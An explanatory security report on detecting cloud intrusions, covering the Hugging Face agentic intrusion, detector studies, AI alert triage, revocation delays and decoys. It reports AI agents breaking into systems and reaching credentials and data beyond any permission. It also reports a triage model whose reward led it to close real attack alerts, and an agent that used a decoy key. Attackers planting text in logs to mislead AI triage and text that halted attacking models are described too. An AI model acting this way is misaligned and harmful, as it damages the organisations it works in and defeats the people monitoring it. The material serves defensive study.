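Both Lee and Hugging Face advise companies to test an open-weight model before they need one in an emergency. Hugging Face adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

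### What the intruders took

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection to the test or to CyberGym, a related benchmark. The agents also read operational records of search queries to the dataset server. Hugging Face found no changes to customers' models, datasets or applications. noze reports that the agents read an internal database without writing to it, and that Hugging Face used network flow records to rule out bulk copying. It could do so only because it had turned those records on beforehand.

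Besides customer data, OpenAI's report covers the four private code repositories, credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging system, and several downloads of private data, including a 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. Some or all of the private data may have come from the five datasets.

The accounts of what happened to the source code are harder to reconcile. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches or workflow changes. OpenAI says agents modified a private repository and made its automated build system run a test command. It says the pull request was closed and its branch deleted without the change reaching production. If the review covered only what remained in the repositories, it could have missed a deleted branch. The code host's audit log would be better evidence of whether such a branch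 had existed.

The agents also left some stolen material in public. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found two public repositories that the agents had used. It listed 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, including stolen files that were mostly intact. Others may have retrieved some of the data too. Hugging Face can use its access logs to see what the agents took, but not to trace every later copy.

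Some of Hugging Face's permission settings limited the damage. Hatagale says the agents issued destructive AWS requests only in a test mode that checks whether a request would be allowed, and that AWS denied all their attempts to make real changes.

### The fixes and how to test them

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its data-processing software and blocked all pods from reaching the service that gives nodes their AWS credentials. It also gave each cluster its own access credential and tightened its checks on new pods. These changes make it harder for an intruder who takes over a worker to get the node's credentials, and they prevent the intruder from using one shared credential to control several clusters.

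According to ZenML, Hugging Face now also rates certain suspicious behaviour as critical and flags tokens used from unexpected places. The token check could catch stolen and forged tokens, but not an agent that uses a worker's token from inside that worker. Hugging Face hasn't published a test of the new alerts, so it isn't clear how often they page someone needlessly.

Lee's post-mortem also recommends planting fake credentials and systems. Any use of one is suspicious, so the alerting system could safely have given such an alert a high severity. The agents tried many of the credentials they found, so they might well have tried a planted one, though nobody has shown that they would have.

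Two companies have used the incident to demonstrate their products. One of them, Elastic, fed mock data based on public reports into Attack Discovery, its tool for linking alerts, to show how it could connect the stages of the attack. The demonstration didn't test whether the tool could find the attack among Hugging Face's normal activity or give it a high enough priority.

Mitiga's *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* describes how Mitiga simulated the intrusion against its own platform. Mitiga scored itself on four criteria that it says determine whether anyone stops such an attack. The exercise can help Mitiga find gaps in its product, but it is weak evidence that the product would outperform a competitor's, because Mitiga chose the criteria and scored the results itself.

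Hatagale proposes a stricter test, in which a company would replay the recorded attack, note which action first triggers an alarm, and check whether the same detector also triggers one during a legitimate data-processing job. The interactive replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* isn't enough for this test, because it shows representative commands with credentials, internal hostnames and other identifying details removed or changed. A fair test would also need Hugging Face's normal logs from the same weekend, since staff had to distinguish the attack from that normal activity.

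## How well detectors perform in published tests

Few outsiders could run the test Hatagale proposes, because companies rarely release their audit logs, which reveal employees' names, internal systems and possible weaknesses. Even researchers at security companies face limits. Nandan and colleagues tested their detector on logs from five organisations, but contracts and laws restricted how long they could keep the data, and they relied on a single expert to judge the results.

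The shortage of realistic public data was already making detectors hard to test properly in 2010, according to *Outside the Closed World* by the computer scientists Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson. They asked why companies seldom used machine learning to detect intrusions, despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding new kinds of attack. They added that errors have serious consequences and that normal network traffic varies greatly. A detector can also report that something is unusual without explaining what it means for the company, which is what an analyst needs to know.

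### Public datasets and vendors' claims

Public data is still scarce. In *Towards Generalizable Context-Aware Anomaly Detection*, Zou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) list seven earlier datasets, some more than 15 years old. None combines logs with measurements such as processor use. Their own dataset, CloudAnoBench, does, but a language model wrote its 1,252 cases. They say they used one because some of the events, such as secret cryptocurrency mining, can't be reproduced safely on real servers.

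Each case covers seven and a half minutes and has 40 to 80 log lines. A second language model and a human reviewer checked the cases. The labels are clear and the dataset includes harmless events that look suspicious, but it tests detectors only on attacks that a language model generated. The detector that Zou and colleagues propose also has a separate check for each predefined type of anomaly, so a good score on their dataset is weak evidence that it can detect attacks outside those types.

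Companies that sell detectors have plenty of real logs, but their accuracy claims often omit the totals they are based on. Vectra's claim about its customers, discussed earlier, is one example. If one session in 100,000 is hostile, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.999 percent of the time. To judge a claim, a buyer needs to know how many sessions the detector examined, how many attacks they included, and how many attacks it missed.

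Three recent studies, by Nandan and colleagues, by Madireddy, and by Elsharkawy, examine cloud and identity logs. A fourth, Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), simulates a whole company and tests what happens when a language model selects which alerts people see.

| Study | Data | Source of the labels | Tested on later data? | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
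| Nandan and colleagues | Real CloudTrail logs, five organisations | One expert, for flagged events only | Yes, roughly the last 3 of 60 days | About 3 to 238 a day per organisation |
| Madireddy | Synthetic identity logs | Not explained | Not stated | 4% of harmless items |
| Elsharkawy | 534 staged runs in a real AWS account | A formula | No, split by policy | None given; the model ranks cases |
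| Canale | Simulated company of 200 people | The simulator | Yes, after 12 hours of learning | 5.8 a day for the complete system |

### How a graph neural network scores an event

A *graph neural network* is a model that learns from connections. In Nandan and colleagues' version, each account and each resource is a point, and each log entry is a line between an account and the resource it used. The model keeps a memory for each point, which is a list of 256 numbers summarising that point's past events. People can't interpret the individual numbers.

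Suppose the document-search program's role reads from the storage location that holds the company's model weights. The network scores the event as follows:

1. It looks up the memories of the role and the storage location, along with those of other points connected to them.
2. It combines these with details of the event, such as the risk of the action, any error, and whether the client software is rare.
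3. It turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the event resembles connections the network has learned to expect, and a score near 0 means that it doesn't.
4. It updates the memories of both points, so a similar event will look more normal next time.

The researchers train the network without labelled attacks. For each real event, they invent one that links the same account to a resource it never used and another that links the same resource to an account that never used it. The network learns to give high scores to real events and low scores to invented ones.

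A first-seen rule treats every first visit by an account to a resource alike, but the network can use connected points to give the visit a higher score if similar accounts use the resource regularly. The score isn't a probability, so the researchers had to choose a threshold by experiment. An event becomes an alert only if it scores 0.5 or less in this model and 0.75 or less in their second model, which ignores the resource.

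### Real logs without known attacks

Over the three test days, the two models raised 1,066 alerts across the five organisations, and the expert judged 942 of them harmless. The simpler count-based score raised 3,358 alerts, of which 3,282 were harmless. About 12 percent of the models' alerts involved some risk, compared with 2 percent for the simpler score.

Most of the risky events were minor. The expert rated only ten of the networks' alerts as medium risk or higher, compared with one of the simpler score's. The four most serious came from one organisation, where accounts that seemed to belong to employees had connected Amazon storage to Windows as a network drive and made destructive requests. Nandan and colleagues describe this as a dangerous practice, but they don't identify an intruder.

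The largest organisation would have received about 238 false alarms a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 40 hours, a full day's work for five analysts. The other four organisations would have received between 3 and 29 a day, which one analyst could manage. According to the paper's summary, the method reduced alerts to about one an hour from "thousands generated by traditional methods". In the paper's results, however, the simpler score raised at most 2,578 alerts in three days, or about 36 an hour.

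Nobody knows how many attacks the networks missed, because the expert reviewed only events that at least one of the methods had flagged. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend checking a random sample of the events that none of the methods flagged.

The networks did miss one event in the comparison. Someone manually deleted a storage location through a browser, and the networks classified the deletion as a repeat of earlier activity because the same account had often used that location. An intruder who deleted model weights through an account that uses them every day might go undetected for the same reason.

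This study partly addresses Sommer and Paxson's objections. It uses real logs, keeps later data for testing, and trains separate models for each organisation, so one company's habits don't define normal behaviour for another. But the data contains no confirmed attacks, so the study can't address their main objection, that machine learning is poor at finding attacks unlike any in its training data.

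### When a third of the test data is hostile

Madireddy also uses a graph neural network and reports much better figures. The network detected 91 percent of attacks, and 93 percent of its alarms were correct. Its false positive rate was 4 percent, compared with 7 percent for a model that processes events as a sequence and 9 percent for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

The paper's abstract mentions real-world data, but its description of the experiments covers only synthetic logs, which imitate 500 users, 60 roles and 300 resources over 30 days. That description omits the share of events that were attacks, but the published rates imply about 37 percent. In 1,000 events with 370 attacks, the detector would catch about 337 attacks and flag 25 of the 630 harmless events, so 93 percent of its alarms would be right.

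Real attacks are far rarer. If one session in 100,000 were hostile, the same detector would be right in only about 1 of every 4,400 alarms, by the calculation used earlier for joining alerts. In Madireddy's test of processing speed, the system handled almost 20,000 events a second. If nearly all of them were harmless, a 4 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 800 false alarms every second.

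*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar rate, with its detector wrongly flagging 6.7 percent of harmless activity. Employees' foreign travel caused about 38 percent of these errors, automated software deployment 31 percent, and administrators' work outside normal hours 21 percent.

The remedies were to let employees report trips in advance, score deployment roles separately, and allow administrators to declare maintenance periods. Together they cut the rate to 4.1 percent. They are sensible and take little effort, but the rate is still about as high as Madireddy's.

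### The same permissions, used differently

Elsharkawy asks the narrower question of whether, when two people make the same change to a company's permissions, their behaviour helps an analyst decide which one to investigate first. Elsharkawy staged 534 cases in a real AWS account, including 208 pairs whose two cases had the same permission policy and surroundings but different behaviour. One pair failed a check, which left 207.

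In one pair, both cases grant full administrator rights. In the harmless version, a familiar role makes the change through Amazon's web console with a second sign-in factor. In the suspicious version, the change comes from unfamiliar client software without a second factor, after failed attempts to list permissions. A model given only the policy must score both the same. With behaviour included, the harmless case scored 16.3 and the suspicious case 24.1.

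The full model ranked the suspicious case above the harmless one in 200 of 207 pairs. Adding information about the surroundings reduced the average error in predicting a case's priority from 4.9 points to 4.5. Adding behaviour from CloudTrail reduced it to 1.3.

The model's score is the sum of separate contributions from each measurement, so an analyst can see that the higher score came from behaviour and not from the policy. This partly addresses Sommer and Paxson's objection about meaning.

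These results are weaker evidence of how well the model catches intruders. The target scores came from a formula that already took account of behaviour, including how unusual the sign-in was, so a model without behavioural data could not have matched them. The study shows that log entries contain enough information to reproduce the formula's priorities, but not that experienced analysts would choose the same ones.

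The data also contained only 12 patterns of behaviour, five harmless and seven hostile. The split between training and test data kept related policies together, but not cases with the same behaviour, so patterns from training could reappear in the test. The study didn't test whether the model would recognise a new pattern.

The model ranks cases, so it has no false positive rate to apply to a real company, but the simulated review queue gives some idea of its usefulness. The full model put 24 of the 30 cases with the highest target scores in its top 25, while the policy-only model put 20 there. Including behaviour didn't improve every result. When analysts could review 50 cases, the version that used information about the surroundings but not behaviour found all 30, and the full model found 28. In a company with only one suspicious change a week, most cases near the top would be harmless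 however well the model ranked them.

### Attacks that came after the rules

Canale proposed a detection design in an essay, then built a simulated company to test it. The company is based on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. Its 200 people and 23 services produce about 415,000 events a day across 35 kinds of log. The simulator adds 26 types of attack and labels every attack event. It also adds harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs.

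The main measure is the share of attacks a method finds while raising at most ten false alarms a day. The table compares five methods over ten simulated runs.

| Method | All attacks found | False alarms a day | Found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Baselines for each identity | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Rules with exceptions for known harmless activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
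| Risk points for each identity | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| Risk points shared between linked identities | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The last two methods give fewer points for rules that fire often, and halve an identity's points every six hours. The final method also passes some of each identity's points to its neighbours. It doesn't pass on points from identities with more than 150 neighbours, to avoid linking everyone who uses the same busy service.

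Sharing points helped mainly with attacks that crossed several parts of the company, such as an administrator's account and then a server. Within the limit of ten false alarms, it raised the detection rate for these attacks from 62 to 81 percent, compared with a rise from 63 to 66 percent for attacks confined to one part. This is some of the clearest published evidence for correlation, although the simulated logs contain nearly every link an investigator would want.

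Canale chose the thresholds for these comparisons after seeing the results of each run, which favours every method. When Canale set the thresholds on three runs and tested them on seven others, the methods that use risk points found about as many attacks as before. The methods averaged between 8.7 and 11 false alarms a day, but each method exceeded ten a day in two to four of the seven runs.

The results were much worse for new types of attack. Canale had written 16 of the attack types when finalizing the rules, and wrote the other ten afterwards. The rules with exceptions detected 85 percent of attacks of the earlier types but only 22 percent of the later ones. With shared risk points, the detection rate fell from 97 to 30 percent. Sommer and Paxson's main objection therefore still applies, here to handwritten rules as much as to learned baselines.

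Part of the decline came from three later attack types that copy large amounts of data in ways no baseline measured. After Canale added baselines for the usual volume at each hour of the day, the system found 29 of 39 such cases without more false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour did not distinguish theft from nightly backups. Canale wrote the new baselines after seeing which attacks the system had missed, so the result shows only that a company can close a gap it already knows about.

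The study also shows the limits of relying on audit and identity logs alone. Without records of what programs, networks and services did while running, a method based on risk points found 28 percent of attacks instead of 72 percent. Removing the identity logs lowered the detection rate by at most eight percentage points. These results partly reflect the choice of attacks, since eight of the 26 types consist of suspicious behaviour inside containers, which audit logs record little about.

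Canale's graph neural network, which was simpler than the one Nandan and colleagues used, did not help much either. In the simulated company, it ranked a random attack connection as more suspicious than a random harmless one 64 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 90 to 94 percent for simply counting each point's connections. This is a good reason to compare any such model with a simple count, though it doesn't show that Nandan and colleagues' network would also do worse.

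Detection was even harder in real logs. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States has published 58 days of sign-in records, containing more than a billion events. The records label the activity of a *red team*, people hired to imitate attackers. Detectors that used a baseline for each identity found 37 percent of the red team's 169 cases, but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, Canale's methods produced only one correct alert, which covered 19 cases. The records come from a single kind of log, so the methods had little to correlate.

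### A language model decides which alerts people see

Canale next tested a language model as the last filter before an analyst. The model received each alert with up to 25 events and background such as the person's job, usual hours and on-call status. The system closed any alert that the model classified as harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

Before AI triage, the detectors had found 39 of 73 attacks and raised about 33 false alarms a day. Google's Gemini 4 reduced the false alarms to 3.3 a day, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks. A smaller Gemini model reduced the false alarms to 2.7 a day but closed every alert for 17 of the attacks. A company that looked only at false alarms would have considered both models a success. AI triage also fell short in the Hugging Face intrusion, where it recognised an attack but did not alert a person quickly.

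In Canale's complete system, the model has less control over which alerts are closed. Severe alerts and those with high risk scores go straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only if it outputs a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated runs, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of these reached analysts regardless of the model's output. With Gemini 4 as the model, the other 25 also reached analysts, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new runs, however, four of the 23 attacks that depended on the model's output did not reach analysts.

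Better detection before the model mattered more than the limits on the model's authority. In one simulated run, a system with Gemini 4 kept 37 percent of attacks when the alerts came from risk points for single identities, and 67 percent when they came from tuned rules and points shared between identities. The number of false alarms was the same in both cases.

Training a small model for the task was riskier. After one round of training on labelled alerts, an open-weight model wrongly closed 36 percent of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Canale then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and the share rose to between 43 and 86 percent in six runs. Under the original reward, closing an alert earned a higher reward than sending it for review whenever the chance of an attack was below 40 percent, which may explain the rise. A second round of ordinary training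 reduced the share to 13 percent.

Attackers can also persuade a language model to close some real alerts by writing plausible explanations into log fields they control.

The complete system's 5.8 false alarms a day amount to about one for every 73,000 events. At the same rate, a company 100 times larger would get about 580 a day. Canale's tests suggest that the number of alarms may grow more slowly than that, but with more missed attacks. With ten times as many people and events, one combined method found 32 percent of attacks at a limit of ten false alarms a day, down from 62 percent.

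The simulated company also faces about 49 attacks a day in the triage tests, far more than a real company does. Its analysts would open about 91 cases a day, and fewer than five would be unrelated to an attack. At a real company, all the cases on most days would be unrelated to an attack.

### Tests of attacks on AI workloads

Only Canale includes an attack aimed specifically at an AI workload, in which an employee's personal evaluation job loads the production *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model's weights. In another type of attack, a service reads 10 to 30 times its usual amount from a dataset, and the simulated company's data includes model weights. The checkpoint attack is one of the ten later types. The complete system found only 14 of 81 cases across all ten, so this result isn't a detection rate for stolen weights.

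Elsharkawy covers stolen passwords, exposed files and misuse of permissions, which an intruder might use to reach an AI workload, but no attack on a model itself. Madireddy simulates a compromised service account but doesn't say that the account runs AI. Nandan and colleagues' real logs may include AI services, but the researchers discarded events that didn't identify a resource in a particular field. AWS's sample record of a Bedrock call names the model in the request parameters, so the researchers may have excluded such calls.

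None of the four studies reports testing a detector on stolen access to a hosted model, a weakened guardrail or a hijacked agent. Permiso and Entro recorded real thieves in decoy accounts, but those accounts had no legitimate activity. A company could come closer to a fair test by repeating the thieves' recorded requests in its own account on an ordinary working day, then counting every other alert its detector raised that day.

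## Response time and attackers who avoid detection

Such a test should also time the response, because a correct alert helps only if somebody acts on it before the intruder finishes. Sysdig has published detailed timelines of two intrusions in which a defender relying on CloudTrail would have had only minutes to prevent the main damage.

### Two fast intrusions

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs an attack of 28 November 2025 from CloudTrail records. The intruder found a working AWS key in public storage, among documents the victim had collected for an AI application. The key belonged to a user account that could read most of the victim's cloud resources and change the code of Lambda functions.

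| Time since the theft | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 0 min | Took the key from public storage |
| 6 min | Failed to assume two administrator roles, then assumed three other roles |
| 8 min | Rewrote a Lambda function that had administrator rights, so that it created a key for an administrator |
| 11 min | Created a new user with full administrator rights |
| 58 min | Made the first of 13 calls to nine hosted models |
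| 1 h 42 min | Rented a machine with eight graphics processors for $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes |
| 1 h 51 min | Lost access to the account |

Brucato and Clark count 19 identities that the intruder used, including five user accounts and 14 sessions of six roles. They infer that a language model helped, partly because the intruder tried to enter accounts with made-up numbers such as 123456789012 and had a script that referred to a nonexistent code repository. An alert on the first model call would have come 50 minutes after the takeover.

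*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes the second intrusion, which took place in May 2026. The intruder exploited a known flaw in an internet-facing Marimo notebook (a web page for writing and running Python code) and copied two cloud credentials from the machine running it. About an hour later, the intruder used one of them to fetch a server login key from AWS's secret store, making 12 requests from 11 addresses in 22 seconds. With that key, the intruder logged in to another server and copied an internal database in less than two minutes.

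In the summary, Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the timeline runs to almost 69 minutes. The part that AWS could record, from the first AWS request to the last database query, took less than six minutes.

Clark infers from the commands that an AI agent was composing them as it went. One command block began with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do", and the intruder requested database tables by guessing their names. These signs fit an agent better than a prepared script. A fast human operator would have posed the same problem for the defender.

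### A delay budget

An intruder keeps access while the log entry is in transit, the detection rule waits to run, someone assesses the alert and the provider applies the block. The table adds up the average delays, in minutes, for three ways of responding.

| Delay | Ten-minute rule, analyst decides | Near-real-time rule, automatic block | Event stream, automatic block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log delivery | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
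| Wait for the rule | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Triage | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Revocation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 19.5 | 7 | 2.4 |

The first column uses the ten-minute schedule of Elastic's Bedrock rule and the average delivery time that Cox measured. The second uses Microsoft Sentinel's near-real-time rules, which run every minute on a two-minute delay. Microsoft limits each customer to 50 of these rules, and its ordinary rules have a built-in five-minute delay. In the third column, a program receives each event through EventBridge, Amazon's service for routing events, without waiting for CloudTrail to write a file. Delivery this way took about 25 seconds in Manivannan and Alharthi's tests. The times for triage and revocation are assumptions, and the table leaves out any time Sentinel needs to import AWS logs.

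In the November attack, the failed attempts to assume administrator roles came six minutes after the key was stolen. If they had set off an alert, the three arrangements would have blocked the key roughly 26, 13 and 8 minutes after the theft. Only the last would have acted before the intruder created a new administrator. A rule that runs every ten minutes can be too late even without the other delays. If it had run just before the log entry arrived, its next run would have been ten minutes later, and the whole takeover took eight minutes.

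All three arrangements would have left time to prevent the model calls and the machine rental, but only if the response covered every identity the intruder had acquired by then. Blocking only the original key would have left the new administrator account active.

Failed attempts are also a doubtful reason for an automatic block, since programmers cause them too. A Lambda function that suddenly creates a key for an administrator is much better evidence of an attack, but by then the takeover has happened.

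The May attack left defenders even less time. If CloudTrail had taken five minutes to deliver the log entry for the first login key request, it would have arrived 31 seconds before the final database query.

### Blocking, restricting or asking first

An automatic block saves the time an analyst would take, but it also stops legitimate work when the alert is wrong. Suppose that wrongly blocking the document-search program costs the company $2,000 before somebody restores it. Some victims of LLMjacking have lost $100,000 a day, or about $700 during ten minutes of triage. At that rate, blocking automatically is worthwhile only if more than 74 percent of the alerts are right.

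If the alert instead concerns a takeover that could cost $500,000, the same calculation shows that an automatic block is worthwhile even if only 0.4 percent of alerts are correct. But the company would then suffer about 250 needless outages for each real attack, and its staff would probably switch the system off long before it saved the company money.

A temporary restriction can avoid much of this problem by denying only some actions. AWS's quarantine policy for exposed keys works this way to avoid disrupting customers' production systems. However, the policy blocks only the actions on its list. When AWS revised the list in 2024, Sysdig counted five newly restricted Bedrock calls, and intruders had already used all five.

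A company can write a stricter list of denied actions for a role whose work it knows. The document-search program, for example, never creates users, changes Lambda functions or rents machines, so software could deny its role these actions at the first suspicious sign without employees noticing. A thief could still query the program's usual model but couldn't use the role to take over the account.

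Human approval makes more sense when the only effective response is a complete shutdown and the loss is growing slowly. The UK Ministry of Justice's *AWS credentials Remediation Process* warns staff that retiring credentials immediately will cause downtime, and tells them to agree an approach quickly with the team that runs the service. Human approval therefore requires someone who knows the service and can be reached at weekends.

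Attackers can also exploit automatic responses. A thief with the document-search program's credential could misuse it on purpose to get the program blocked. Manivannan and Alharthi add that text planted in a log by an attacker could misdirect an AI system that responds to incidents. Steps that are easy to undo are therefore safer to automate. Kruse, in *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, recommends disabling a key before deleting it, because an administrator can restore a disabled key if an application still needs it.

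### Access that outlasts a revoked key

Disabling a stolen long-term AWS key prevents the thief from using it to obtain more temporary credentials, but doesn't cancel those already issued, because each is a separate secret with its own expiry time. Temporary credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

AWS checks a temporary credential's permissions at every request, so an administrator can make the credential useless by denying it all permissions. Kruse gives a policy that denies any request made with a credential issued before a chosen time. Such a policy, applied to the document-search program's role, would block any copies of the credential that a thief had taken to a laptop. It would also block the program until the program obtained a new credential. A thief who still controlled the pod could obtain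 a new one too.

AWS also describes how to block a single session, for example by its source identity, without affecting anyone else who uses the role. This disrupts production less, but responders have to know which session is the attacker's.

Defenders also have to block the right identity. A session obtained by assuming a role has the role's permissions, so denying all permissions to the user who assumed it has no effect on that session. In the November attack, defenders would have had to block six roles as well as five users.

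Google Cloud explains that nobody can revoke a service account's token before it expires. Tokens normally last up to 60 minutes, or up to 12 hours if the customer has extended the limit. The customer can instead disable the service account, which immediately cuts off every program that uses it, or apply a policy that denies access to sensitive services during the investigation. Google advises waiting at least an hour before re-enabling the account, because the stolen token might otherwise work again.

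Microsoft can cancel some tokens immediately when an administrator disables an application's identity. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, this works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, so it doesn't cover calls to a hosted model. It also excludes managed identities and requires the application's developers to opt in.

Even a deleted key may keep working for a while. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon's article for the security company Aikido, describes ten trials in which researchers deleted a Google API key and kept sending requests with it. The last successful request came 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 percent in another.

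Google's newer keys for its Gemini models stopped working about a minute after they were revoked, and service account keys after about five seconds. Google declined to change the behaviour of the older keys. Revoking an older key could take longer than detecting the attack, so Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes and watching for further use of the key during that time.

Intruders can also leave themselves a way back in that doesn't depend on the stolen credential. In November, the intruder prepared a Lambda function that would give new Bedrock credentials to anyone who visited its web address, but lost access before deploying it. If the function had been deployed, the company would have had to find and remove it as well as revoke every stolen key.

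### Attackers who adapt

Some intruders try to turn off logging. On AWS, CloudTrail records a request to stop a trail as a management event, so the defender can set an alert for the attempt. Better still, an organisation-wide policy can deny the request to everyone except a few administrators, and the trail can deliver its files to a separate account that the intruder's credentials can't reach. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* also describes how to validate the files, which can reveal later changes or deletions. Validation can't restore a deleted file, so the company still needs a second copy.

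An intruder might instead interfere with the storage that receives the log files. CloudTrail retries delivery to unreachable storage for 30 days, so the evidence may survive, but detection stops in the meantime. A company can detect this interference by sending a harmless request every minute and raising an alert if the request's log entry doesn't arrive. Cox has suggested sending a similar steady stream of requests to see whether it shortens CloudTrail's delay in regions with little activity.

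Intruders also spread their requests over many network addresses. In November the intruder used a tool to change address with every request, and in May the requests came through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs at many locations. A rule that counts requests per address would have found little in either case. Defenders can detect this by counting by credential, identity and resource instead. If a program normally calls from two or three addresses, its key being used from 11 addresses within 22 seconds is a much clearer warning than any single address.

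Manivannan and Alharthi's prototype starts a new group whenever the address changes, so it would have divided 12 such requests into at least 11 groups. They have outlined a later stage that would rejoin groups and give a shared identity more weight than a shared address, but they haven't built it.

Attackers who stay within normal volumes are harder to detect. The intruder in November made 13 model calls over 53 minutes, too few to stand out in most accounts that use AI. The choice of models might have exposed the intruder, since Brucato and Clark call the use of a model that nobody in the account uses "a red flag". Running totals over weeks can expose someone who takes a little every day. But if an intruder sends a modest number of ordinary questions to the usual model from the usual machine, the defender may have nothing to detect. The detection threshold still limits how much the intruder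 can take, because staying below it means working slowly.

Clark expects AI agents to weaken rules that match a particular order of commands, since an agent can choose a different order for each victim. He recommends watching for what the intruder needs to accomplish, such as reading credentials or gaining administrator rights. This agrees with MITRE's 2019 argument for rules based on techniques, although such rules still produce false alarms.

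### Decoys

A *decoy* is a fake credential, file or service that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. An alert on its use doesn't require a baseline of normal activity, and it works even if an intruder moves slowly or changes IP address.

Manivannan and Alharthi's July 2026 study used a storage location called "corp_finance_archive_2023", filled with invented files such as a list of keys. An AI agent investigated each visit and wrote a report. The agent fully reconstructed nine of ten staged attacks. In the six attacks that involved reading files, it named every file taken. The researchers found no claim in its reports that they couldn't trace to the evidence.

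The reports arrived four to five minutes after the first event. Log delivery took 25 seconds, waiting for further activity took 180, gathering context took 35 and writing the report took 60. Elsewhere the paper gives the wait as 15 minutes, which would bring the total to 17 minutes.

The researchers scored the reports themselves and didn't compare the system with any other method. The most serious gap is that they didn't test whether an intruder could recognise and avoid the decoy, which raises no alert unless someone touches it.

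The argument that decoys lead to fewer investigations is more persuasive. In an account with a million events a day, a detector that flags one event in 10,000 triggers 100 investigations a day. A decoy triggers one only when somebody touches it, however busy the account is.

Whether decoys fool AI attackers is a newer question. Tracebit, which sells decoys, points out that an AI model can check large amounts of data for signs that something is fake, such as a key nobody has used for six months. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested decoy credentials against three models of an attacker's scanner. The modelled scanners flagged 39.1 percent of credentials made from a template and 13 percent of those tailored to the organisation.

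Tracebit then tested ten leading AI models in a live AWS environment. The models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the decoys gave about eight minutes' warning, according to SecurityBrief UK. Eight minutes would be enough for either automatic response in the delay budget, but not for the ten-minute rule and an analyst.

Tracebit has also tried to use decoys to stop attacks. In a July 2026 study of five models and 152 runs, it planted text intended to make an attacking model halt. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator rights in 93 percent of runs without the text and in none with it. Tracebit has an obvious interest in this result. A human attacker could also ignore the text, and attackers may find ways to filter it out.

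In *Optional Traps*, independent researcher Ghifiardi (2026) measured the effect of a decoy separately from that of ordinary repairs. Ghifiardi asked a small AI model to export records from a test service that leaked a real key. The table shows the results of 20 sessions under each condition.

| Condition | Records exported | Attacker blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The service leaks a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
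| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented every theft, so the decoy prevented no additional ones. The decoy did identify the attacker and trigger a block, which removing the leak alone couldn't do. A decoy's placement also matters. In an earlier trial, another model ignored several decoys because it had already found the real key.

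Ghifiardi also found that a legitimate AI agent can set off a decoy alert, which is assumed to mean an intruder. One agent that already had the correct key fetched the decoy, used it instead and was blocked. The experiments involved one artificial service and small models, so they don't show how often this would happen in a company. But they suggest that a company with many AI agents should respond to a decoy alert with a short, reversible block, such as the 15-minute block Ghifiardi used.

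### What prevention does better

Permission limits block forbidden actions immediately, whereas detection has to wait for logs to arrive and for someone to judge the alert. The November takeover required both a user who could rewrite a Lambda function and a function with administrator rights. If the victim had removed either the user's permission or the function's administrator rights, that route would have been closed, however fast the intruder worked. Brucato and Clark also recommend organisation-wide policies that allow only approved models and machine types, which could have blocked most of the abuse that followed the takeover.

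Short-lived credentials deal with a different weakness, keys that people leaked long ago and forgot. Truffle Security, which searches for exposed secrets, rechecked 10,616 complete AWS key pairs from public sources and found that 9,308 (88 percent) still worked, according to eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active*. If the keys had been temporary, nearly all would have expired before anyone checked.

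AWS (2025) introduced policy settings that cap the lifetime of new long-term Bedrock API keys or refuse requests made with them. But even a 12-hour short-term key lasts 90 times as long as the November takeover took.

Preventing attacks by limiting permissions also has drawbacks. Somebody has to work out what each program needs, and a permission that is too narrow can break the program, just as a mistaken block can. Permissions also can't stop a thief who makes only requests the program is allowed to make, so the company still needs detection or a spending cap to limit that loss.
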